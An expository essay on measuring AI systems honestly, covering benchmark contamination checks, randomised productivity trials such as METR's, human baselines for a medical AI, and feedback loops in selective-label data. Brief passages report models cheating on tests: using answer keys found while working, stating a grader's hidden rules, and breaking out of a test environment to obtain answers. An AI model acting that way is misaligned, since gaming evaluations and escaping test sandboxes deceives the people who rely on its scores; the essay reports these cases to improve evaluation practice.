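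Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. Most developers don't publish this data, so outsiders usually can't search it for the questions. Even when the data is public, a search for matching text misses reworded questions, which can still raise the score, as Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability*.

An auditor without access to the training data can write new questions as hard as the old ones and give both sets to the model. If the model scores much lower on the new set, its score on the old set is probably partly due to memorization.

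### GSM1k

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models were scoring over 95% on its test questions, and many researchers suspected contamination. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for it with GSM1k, a newly commissioned set of 1,205 problems.

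The writers saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one with that number of steps, without using AI. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. That step and a quality check reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The answers still tended to be slightly larger numbers than in GSM8K, which can make a problem harder for a language model, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's.

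They checked the match in three ways:

- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem from a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from the old set and 4.36 from the new one.
- Two language models trained on text from before 2021, and so before GSM8K existed, scored about the same on both sets.

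The first check is the most convincing. In the second, the difference is smaller than its standard error, so the new problems could be somewhat easier or harder. The two old models were poor at maths, and when a model fails nearly every problem, its score is little evidence of how hard the problems are.

The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Scores fell for Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dropped little or not at all. Even the models that dropped had some real ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

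If memory caused the drops, the models most familiar with GSM8K should have dropped most. Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity by the probability a model gives to the text of the old test, averaged over its $c$ characters:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is a token and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. Models that assigned the text higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean both measures put the models in the same order).

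The link is fairly weak, and some models don't fit it at all. One Mistral-based maths model had one of the largest gaps but little familiarity with the test. Its developers trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the second model passed on the right way to solve GSM8K problems. The Llemma models were very familiar with the test but had almost no gap.

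A model can also score lower on new questions when none of the old ones leaked. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model that would all score 85% in the long run, tests each on the same 1,000 questions and releases the one with the highest score. If the versions' lucky and unlucky answers are unrelated, the winner's score will be about two points too high on average. New questions would remove those two points as well. The cause hardly matters to a buyer, since the old score was too high, but an auditor shouldn't accuse a developer of training on the test because of a lower score alone.

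### Separating memory from difficulty

The company's auditor writes a new set of customer-service questions, and the model scores 82% on it, 6 points less than on the public test. Before blaming memory, the auditor has to find out whether the new questions are harder. Write $M$ for the points the model gains on the old test from memory, and $D$ for how much easier the old questions are for someone who has seen neither set:

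$$\text{gap} = M + D$$

To estimate $D$, the auditor gives both sets of questions to people who have seen neither and to a language model whose training ended before the public test appeared.

| | Old questions | New questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under audit | 88% | 82% | 6 |
| People | 90% | 87% | 3 |
| Older model | 71% | 68% | 3 |

$D$ is 3 points in both comparisons, which leaves 3 for $M$. About half of the gap comes from memory (or from picking the luckiest version) and half from the new questions being harder.

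The subtraction combines the errors of both gaps. With 1,200 questions in each set and one answer to each, the model's gap has a 95% margin of about 2.8 points and the people's gap about 2.5, so the margin on $M$ is about 3.8. It is slightly smaller if the same questions are hard for both people and the model. On these numbers, the auditor still couldn't be sure that memory had helped at all, and would need larger sets to find out.

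The questions that are hard for people can also differ from those that are hard for models, as with the large numbers in GSM1k. An older model avoids that problem but is usually weaker, and a difference between the old and new questions that lowers a weak model's score by 3 points might lower a strong one's by only 1. I would want both comparisons, and would worry if they gave different results.

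Braun argues that sets of questions split by date are not comparable, because topics and vocabulary change. This is a problem for auditors who use questions that appeared after the model's training ended instead of writing new ones. In several published tests of whether a model had seen a text, a program could separate the "seen" from the "unseen" texts without using the model. The company would have the same problem if it compared last year's refund requests with this month's, because its products and policies have changed. Braun's standard is that, assuming no contamination, someone who sees only the text of a question should be unable to guess which set it came from. The odd-one-out check on GSM1k comes close to testing this.

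### Matching bug fixes from the same projects

Writing new questions is harder when each one is a task from real work. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified requires an AI to fix a real bug reported in a public software project. The bug reports and accepted fixes are all online.

An earlier study had found that models were much better at naming the files to change on SWE-bench tasks than on tasks from other projects. But those projects may simply have been harder, or less familiar to the models. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, looked for fairer controls. They paired each of 199 SWE-bench tasks with a bug fix that

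- came from the same project but was not in SWE-bench,
- was accepted within a year of the SWE-bench fix,
- changed about the same number of files (at most one more or fewer),
- had a report within 200 words of the same length, and
- fell on the same side of the date when GPT-4.1's training data ends.

A program chose the closest overall match from 5,172 candidates and used none of them twice. The researchers finished the pairing before looking at any model's answers, so they couldn't favour controls that gave the result they expected.

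Sixty-three of the SWE-bench bug reports and 57 of the controls named the file that needed fixing, which gives away the answer. The researchers dropped the 98 pairs in which at least one report did this, and one more pair whose reports both described the same bug. The remaining 100 pairs had much shorter reports than the dropped ones, so the result may not hold for longer reports.

In the first test, a model read a bug report and named up to three files to change, without access to the code.

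| | SWE-bench tasks | Matched controls | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | +10 | −3 to +23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | +7 | −7 to +21 |

Both models did better on SWE-bench, but gaps of this size could be due to chance. Judging by the width of the interval, reliably detecting a 10-point gap would take about 350 pairs.

Even a clear gap could have meant either that a model remembered the SWE-bench Verified tasks or that those tasks were easier. They may have been easier because people had picked them partly for their well-written reports, which would widen the gap. But the controls had been public just as long, and the gap would be too small if a model remembered both kinds of task. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

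In the second test, the model was also told which file to change and had to reproduce the accepted fix. A program counted an answer as a success if it contained at least one distinctive line of that fix exactly, ignoring spaces. It found only 3 successes in 168 answers. Yang and colleagues then read a sample and agreed that five answers reproduced part of a fix. The program had caught one of the five, and its other two successes were mistakes. As a negative control, they also ran the program on fixes from unrelated tasks. It correctly found nothing, but a program that misses almost everything would pass that check too. They therefore drew no conclusion from the second test. Without the human readers, they might have reported that models almost never remember the fixes.

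### Models that recite the test

Some contamination is obvious without any matching. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave base models a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let them keep generating text after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, in order and with the right answers. One reproduced a programming problem, including the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble".

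Four models were tested on 20 benchmarks in November 2026. A question counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer, none of which had been in its input. The last column gives the average score when every leaked question counts as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval (programming) leaked | GSM8K leaked | OpenBookQA (science) leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
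|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

Baidu's ERNIE model drops from first place to last. Its adjusted scores understate its ability, though, because it could probably have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, so it solved about 86% of those, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. Some of the questions counted as not leaked may have been in its training data too, since a model can memorize a question without reciting it perfectly. Recitation is very strong evidence that a model was trained on a test, but new questions are the better way to measure how much that raised its score.

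Results on the WinoGrande benchmark show why even exact recitation needs a control. All four models appeared to leak between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, including the two that leaked little else. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that has just read one sentence can easily write the other. Qin and colleagues report these matches but don't treat them as leaks.

Finished models show signs of the same problem. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 83.8% of the time on the originals and 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Part of that drop could be because the changed tasks were harder. Results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which checks an agent's work against rules hidden from the agent, are more difficult to explain away. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four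 ranges that the hidden check uses when it was asked for its instructions. During ordinary work, it stated rules of this kind in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An AI judge counted these cases, so a few may be wrong.

### When the gap is zero

An old score can be contaminated even if it matches the new one, though a developer will want to call it clean. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) explains how similar reasoning can fail. The paper studies methods that try to stop a contaminated model from using its memory while it answers. Researchers usually judge such a method by comparing the treated model's average score with a clean model's on the same questions, and count a gap of zero as success.

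Suppose a clean model solves each of two questions half the time. The treated model solves one of them 80% of the time, because it still remembers the answer, and the other 20% of the time, because the treatment has damaged it. Both models average 50%, so the gap is zero, yet the treated model is 30 points off on each question. Hou and colleagues therefore ask each question many times and average the sizes of the differences, ignoring their signs:

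$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \left|\,p_{\text{treated}}(q) - p_{\text{clean}}(q)\,\right|$$

This is zero only if the two models match on every question. (They also group the questions by difficulty, because otherwise a treatment that made the model fail everything would look good on a test that the clean model mostly fails.)

Averages can hide the same thing when one model answers an old set and a new one. Suppose half of the customer-service questions are about refunds and half are about deliveries:

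| | Refunds | Deliveries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old questions | 95% | 81% | 88% |
| New questions | 85% | 91% | 88% |

The model may have memorised the old questions about refunds, while the new questions about delivery happen to be easier. The auditor can compare the two sets topic by topic, using people's scores to correct for differences in difficulty within each topic. They can't compare question by question, because an old question has no exact match in the new set.

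Even a model that has never seen the GSM8K questions may score differently on GSM8K and GSM1k. GSM1k seems to be slightly easier, and some Claude models scored higher on it. If it is 2 points easier, a model that scores the same on both tests has gained 2 points on GSM8K from memory.

A model with no gap between its scores on old and new questions may still have been trained on the old ones. It can remember an answer without using it, or be able to solve the problem without it. The Llemma developers found a few GSM8K problems in their training text, but their models did just as well on new ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the leading models' small gaps. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have kept the test out of its largest model's training data alone.

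### Keeping new questions new

A new test set loses its value once developers can train on it, so Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first. They promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. But to test a closed model, they had to send every question to its developer's servers. They thought developers don't usually train on such data, but couldn't check this.

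In October 2026 a user known as Binkg accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of training a model on private test questions, as TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* recounts. The test, AA-Omniscience, has roughly 6,000 questions, of which only 600 are public. The testers had put the questions to an earlier MiniMax model through the company's own service, and Binkg suspected that MiniMax had kept them to train its next model, which did surprisingly well. To test this, Binkg changed a question so that the right answer changed too. Other models gave the new answer, but MiniMax's gave the old one. The question was one of the public ones, so the result suggests that the model had memorised it, not that the private questions had leaked, and the accusation remains unproven.

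Test questions can also leak through companies that handle them between the auditor and the model. Between July and November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore sent AI services nearly two million messages containing fake but traceable passwords and links. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports signs of compromise at at least three hosting providers. Some links were opened days later, even though the service had promised not to store anything. An auditor could plant similar links among the test questions to detect leaks, though unopened links wouldn't prove that the questions were safe.

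An AI agent with tools can look for a test's answers while it works, even if it never saw the test in training. When Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches based on 20 SWE-bench tasks, 7 led straight to the solution and another 23 led part of the way. They also examined nine set-ups on a public leaderboard for agents and found that in four, the testing software had leaked test material. CheatBench measures how often models take shortcuts, such as using an answer key they come across. Grok cheated 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of their test environment and obtained the answers, as Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recall in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*.

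The auditor should keep the answers on a machine the model cannot reach and mark the responses there. If the weights are public, the auditor can run the model offline on their own computers, so the questions stay on site.

An auditor of a closed model benefits from writing more questions than the audit needs. Zhang and colleagues kept back a small number of finished problems that they never sent to any model. The company's auditor could go further by randomly dividing 2,400 new questions into two halves, using one now and keeping the other private. The auditor would then test the next model on both halves. Because the split was random, the two scores can be compared directly, without using people or older models to correct for difficulty. After that test, the second half is no longer private, and the auditor has to write another.

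## Trials with people who work without the AI

A model can score well on new questions without helping the people who use it. Suppose the invented company gives its 60 support staff a version of the assistant that drafts replies for them to edit. The drafts might save time, or correcting them might take longer than writing replies from scratch. To find out, the company needs a control group that works without the drafts, with staff or tasks assigned to it at random.

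### Randomising tasks, people or schools

If the company randomises requests, each person gets AI drafts for about half of theirs. Each worker, fast or slow, then counts about equally in both groups, so even a small trial can be fairly precise. However, staff may pick up good phrases from the drafts and use them in the replies they write alone, which makes the drafts look less useful than they are.

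Randomising people reduces this problem, because half of the staff never see a draft. But the comparison then includes all the differences between fast and slow workers. The formula for the worth of a panel of judges applies here too. If each of the 60 people answers 100 requests, and the times for any two requests from one person have a correlation of 0.1, the 6,000 requests are worth only about

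$$\frac{6000}{1 + 99 \times 0.1} \approx 550$$

independent ones. When people share an office or a teacher, researchers often randomise whole offices, classes or schools, which leaves even fewer independent units.

### METR's first trial

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomised tasks in a trial with 16 software developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

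1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.
3. If so, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. If not, the developer had to work without generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language model. Search engines were allowed in both cases, although some use AI behind the scenes.
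4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it for review by a colleague. The developer then reported the time spent, including any changes the reviewer asked for.

The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and they took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

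Listing the tasks before the coin flip also settled in advance what counted as output. Some earlier studies counted lines of code, but AI can write more lines without getting more done. In this trial, the developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain.

Becker and colleagues also used the forecasts to correct for differences in task difficulty. A simple ratio of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the coin flips happened to result in slightly harder tasks for the AI group. The correction reduced the estimate to 19%.

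The developers' detailed knowledge of their projects, which the AI lacked, explains the slowdown better than inexperience with the tools. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the slowdown was larger on kinds of task they had done before. Rogelberg (2026), in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, reports that the developers were new to the tools, but this is only partly right. According to Becker and colleagues, 93% had used tools like ChatGPT before, although only 44% had used Cursor, and those with Cursor experience were slowed down about as much as the rest.

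### Following the assignment

People don't always follow their random assignment. The researchers found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings of the developers' work. In 16.4% of the recorded tasks where AI was allowed, the developer didn't use it.

Removing tasks from the AI group because developers didn't use AI for them can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose each group has ten tasks, eight that take two hours and two that take half an hour, and AI makes no difference to any of them. Both groups average 1.7 hours. If the developers don't use AI for the two short tasks and the analyst drops them, the AI group averages 2 hours, and AI seems to make tasks take 18% longer. If the analyst instead moves them to the control group, that group's average falls to 1.5 hours and the apparent slowdown rises to 33%.

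The remedy is to analyse every case in the group it was randomly assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. This measures the effect of allowing people to use the tool, including their decisions not to use it. Companies usually want to know this effect because they can't make people use a tool well after buying it.

Blinding is harder because developers know whether they are using AI, and several said that being in the trial had led them to overuse it. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) got around this problem in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. They gave 165 pupils at five British schools online maths tutoring in which an AI drafted some of the tutors' messages. Each message went through an expert tutor, and the pupils believed they were chatting with a person in every session.

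The company can't hide the drafts from its staff, but it can still have the finished replies marked blind, as before. It needs those marks as well as the times, because staff could save time by sending worse replies. It should also take the times from its own logs. METR's main result relies on hours the developers reported, and they might have misjudged those as badly as they misjudged the savings.

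### The second trial

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, including agents that can write whole pieces of software on their own. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time a task took when AI was allowed:

| | Estimated change | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
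| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial suggests that AI had begun to save time, although both of its intervals include zero. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of the developers who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said AI could finish certain tasks in 2 hours that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the rules.

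A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70% of tasks and 60% on the other 30%, and developers withhold exactly that 30%. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the average saving is

$$0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 21.5\%$$

but the trial shows 5%. More tasks of the same kind would only measure the 5% more precisely. If the withheld tasks would take five times as long by hand as the others, the saving is 42.5% of the total time.

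METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. I think that's likely, but nobody timed the withheld tasks, and the first trial showed how wrong developers can be about how much time AI saves them. If AI saves no time on the 30%, the true average in the example is 3.5%, which is lower than the trial's figure. A developer might also never have attempted a 20-hour task without AI, in which case it's misleading to say that AI saved 18 hours.

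Withholding tasks at least leaves a fair comparison among the tasks that remain, but dropping tasks after random assignment doesn't. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. Suppose each group has ten tasks, eight that take an hour without AI and two that take six. If AI saves 10% on all of them, the averages should be 1.8 hours with AI and 2 without. But if developers abandon the two long tasks in the control group, its average drops to 1 hour, and AI appears to make tasks take 80% longer.

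The measured times also became less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while waiting for an agent and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

### METR's six remedies

Shorter trials with higher pay would address the cause most directly, since people are more willing to work without the AI for a few days and for more money. In the first trial, roughly 490 hours of work cost about $74,000 in pay. At the same hourly rate and average task length, 800 tasks would cost about $240,000. But a short trial can't show whether people get better at using a tool over several months.

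When researchers assign **fixed tasks**, developers can't withhold the ones they would rather do with AI. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers did the same complex task, and those with AI took about 21% less time, though the confidence interval was wide. But people who dislike working without AI can still refuse to take part, and the result may depend on the task the researchers chose.

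Randomising developers, so that each one uses AI for everything or for nothing, also removes most of the reason to withhold particular tasks. But if people won't give up AI for half of their tasks, even fewer will agree to random assignment that might take it away altogether. The trial would also be less precise, as in the calculation for the company's staff.

**Questionnaires** are easy to run, but METR's first trial is strong evidence against asking people how much time they save. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a better question. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. This measures how much they value the agents, but people can value a tool that doesn't make them faster. Many developers in METR's first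 trial kept using Cursor, and some said that AI made the work take less effort.

Observational data requires nobody to give up AI, but it also provides no control group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal records and surveys, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the evaluators estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. A before-and-after comparison has the same weakness here as it had for students' colds, because other things changed at the same time.

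Evaluations of agents working alone need no human volunteers, but they don't measure what happens when people use the agents. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that, on some of the same projects, an agent could often get the core of a task right but leave out tests and documentation. An evaluation that checked only the core would have given impressive results while the developers were getting slower. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these evaluations are also becoming more difficult as models improve.

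Of the six, I would choose fixed tasks in short, well-paid trials. The company has an easier solution, because it decides which requests its staff answer. It can take requests from the queue at random and flip the coin only after an employee has accepted one, so nobody can withhold the requests the drafts would help with most. It still has to count the requests staff abandon.

### What the Tennessee trial compared

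A trial's result also depends on what the control group gets instead. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied pupils in remedial maths at 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to practise on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. That gave them 53 groups. Pupils in the programme improved slightly more than the control group, by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year.

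The control grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools already included practice software of some kind, without an AI tutor. The trial therefore measures the whole programme against normal practice. It can't show how much the tutor added, because no group used Khan Academy alone. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *AI-Powered Tutoring*, explains that every pupil in the programme would get the tutor in order to maximise the statistical power for estimating the full effect. That was a reasonable choice, because reliably detecting a tutor effect half as large as the programme's yearly effect would have required roughly ten times as many groups.

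Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, but they base this on a separate, non-randomised study. That study found an average gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice, and 0.0086 in the most efficient classrooms. Their own estimate is 0.0072, with an interval from about zero to 0.015. These figures are consistent with the AI tutor contributing either nothing or half of the gain.

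The records of what pupils did are more convincing. The median pupil messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. Pupils hardly used the tutor, so it is unlikely to have contributed much.

Trials with other control groups measure different things. The British trial compared AI-drafted tutoring with human tutors, and the pupils did at least as well with the AI. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal) studied 83 Indian schools that all had Khan Academy and varied only the support for using it, so any difference came from the support. A reader who knew only that all three trials were about educational software might think their results conflicted.

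The Tennessee trial also shows why analysis by assigned group matters in practice. Pupils left remedial maths once they had caught up. If the researchers had followed only those who stayed, they would have dropped the pupils the programme helped most. They kept everyone in the analysis, although about 40% of the sample no longer attended the remedial sessions by the final term.

This lowers the average effect, since pupils who have left get no further practice. Dividing the second year's effect of 0.084 by the share of time pupils spent in the programme, about 0.6, gives roughly 0.14 for a full year of participation. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Khan, prefers to "anchor on" this larger figure. It is a legitimate estimate for pupils who take part all year, but it assumes that the programme stops helping pupils when they leave.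 If they keep some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high. A school district estimating the effect on its whole remedial intake should use the smaller figures.

### How good is the human baseline?

In October 2026 Microsoft published a comparison between doctors and MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians correctly diagnosed 36.1%. In 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

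The doctors could consult reference materials. In an earlier version of the test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft claimed that its system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. But The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that those 21 physicians had to work without the search engines, textbooks and colleagues that doctors normally consult.

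A language model without Microsoft's coordination is another possible control. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, diagnosed 78.9% of the cases correctly.

| Compared with | Their accuracy | MAI-DxO's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General physicians without aids (2025) | 19.9% | 85.5% |
| General physicians with reference materials (2026) | 36.1% | 83.2% |
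| GPT-5 alone (2026) | 78.9% | about 83% |

The system's accuracy hardly changes from row to row, but its advantage shrinks from 66 points to about 4. Some of the difference between the first two rows may be due to different doctors rather than the reference materials.

The second row would matter most to a clinic without AI, and the third to a hospital that already uses GPT-5. That hospital would also care about the estimated savings from coordination, roughly $3,000 per case in testing costs. Coordination raised the accuracy of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.4% to nearly 69%, so even the contribution of Microsoft's software depends on what it is compared with.

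Specialists and hospital teams, who usually handle cases this difficult, didn't take part. The results also don't show how well doctors would do with the system's help. To find that out, Microsoft would have to randomise which doctors or cases had the system, much as METR did with developers.

### When everyone has used AI

A company that starts its trial late may have no staff left who are used to working without AI. It can still take the tool away from a random half of its staff, but it will measure the effect of losing the tool, which may not equal the effect of getting it. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI again to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

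Suppose a task takes 100 minutes for someone who has never used AI, and 80 minutes once they have the tool. People who have relied on AI for two years might need 110 minutes without it, because they are out of practice. A trial with these people would then show a saving of 27%, although the tool originally saved 20%. A trial can also understate the saving, if people have learned useful methods from the AI and keep using them without it.

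Using an older model as the control is better than hiring people who have never used AI, because they probably differ from other staff in age, interests or willingness to try new things. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

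Everyone had a capable AI, which probably makes it easier to recruit people and keep them. But the pilot doesn't measure what AI adds compared with no AI. If people with Opus 4.6 were twice as fast as people without AI, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as people without AI on that task. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down, as earlier models slowed METR's first developers, they would be less than 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as without AI.

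A company that hasn't introduced a tool yet should run the trial before it does. Timing a few hundred requests now is much easier than recreating the conditions later, though the times will become less useful as the work changes.

### Withholding a useful tool

People who object that it is wrong to keep a helpful tool from a control group are assuming that the tool helps. METR's first trial is a good reason to be careful about that assumption, since the developers and both groups of experts were confident that the tool would help and were wrong. When there is real doubt, the people who get an untested tool may end up worse off than the control group.

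Withholding the AI is harder to justify when earlier evidence strongly favours it and a mistake could do serious harm. Keeping a probable diagnosis from a sick patient is more serious than making a paid developer work more slowly for a few hours. Microsoft's next study, with a Boston hospital, avoids this problem because patients who consent will use the system alongside their normal treatment. Researchers will compare the system's recommendations with the doctors' decisions, but they won't measure whether patients recover better when doctors follow its advice.

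A control group can still receive help. The Tennessee pupils kept their usual lessons, which is fairer to them than getting nothing and makes the result more useful to other schools.

For the company, the easiest fair method is a staggered start. If it can train only ten people a week to use the drafts, it can draw lots for the order and use those still waiting as the control group. Everyone has the drafts after six weeks, so the trial measures only the early effects, while people are still learning. To measure later effects, the company would have to withhold drafts from a random share of requests for longer, and it should decide in advance how large a benefit would end the trial.

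## Keeping a random sample outside the system's decisions

Once a system goes into full use after a trial, its decisions affect the records that people use to evaluate it. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Which outcomes are recorded depends on earlier decisions, so the cases with recorded outcomes aren't a random sample. Their main example was bail, where a judge who jails a defendant can't find out whether that person would have returned to court.

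D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem at a company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. When an officer had made a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. There was no such record for loans that the officer had refused but the AI would have made.

Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants. The AI would have approved 650, of whom the officers approved 500 and refused 150. Of the 500, 40 defaulted. The default rate among the AI's 650 borrowers could be anywhere from 6% (40 of 650), if none of the 150 would have defaulted, to 29% (190 of 650), if all of them would have. A company that reports 8% (40 of 500) is assuming that the 150 would have repaid as often as the 500, even though officers refused them, perhaps for reasons nobody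 recorded.

A randomised trial can get round part of the problem. Suppose officers working alone approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 540 repay. Officers who see the AI's advice approve 640 of another 1,000, of whom 580 repay. Nobody knows how many good borrowers were turned away in either group. But the trial assigned applicants at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of good borrowers, and the officers with AI advice must have turned away about 40 fewer of them. D'Amour explains that this result, which comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues, applies to two systems that both make real decisions. For an AI that has only made recommendations, the trial still gives only a range of possible values.

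### Patrols and crime records

Police decisions also create new records. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) took the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts to police forces, and ran it on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. In those records, two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Estimates based on a national health survey suggested that people used drugs at similar rates across the city.

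The algorithm mostly picked places the police already knew, and it would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white ones. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and added those crimes to its data. With increasing confidence, the algorithm estimated that most crime happened in the places it had targeted.

HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* argues that the feedback result holds even if, as critics objected, people don't always take drugs at home and PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. Even if the records start out representative, they stop being so once police use them to decide where to patrol.

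Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved this for a simple model. One officer covers two areas. A visit to area A turns up a crime 10% of the time, and a visit to area B 11% of the time. An urn contains balls marked A or B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols that area, and adds another ball with the same letter after finding a crime. If 60% of the balls say B, then B's expected share of the new balls is

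$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.11}{0.6 \times 0.11 + 0.4 \times 0.10} = 62.3\%$$

B's share of the new balls is always slightly larger than its share of the balls already in the urn, so in the long run the officer goes only to B. If patrols were in proportion to crime, the officer would go there 52% of the time. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each kind the urn started with. Adding crimes that residents report, which don't depend on patrols, reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

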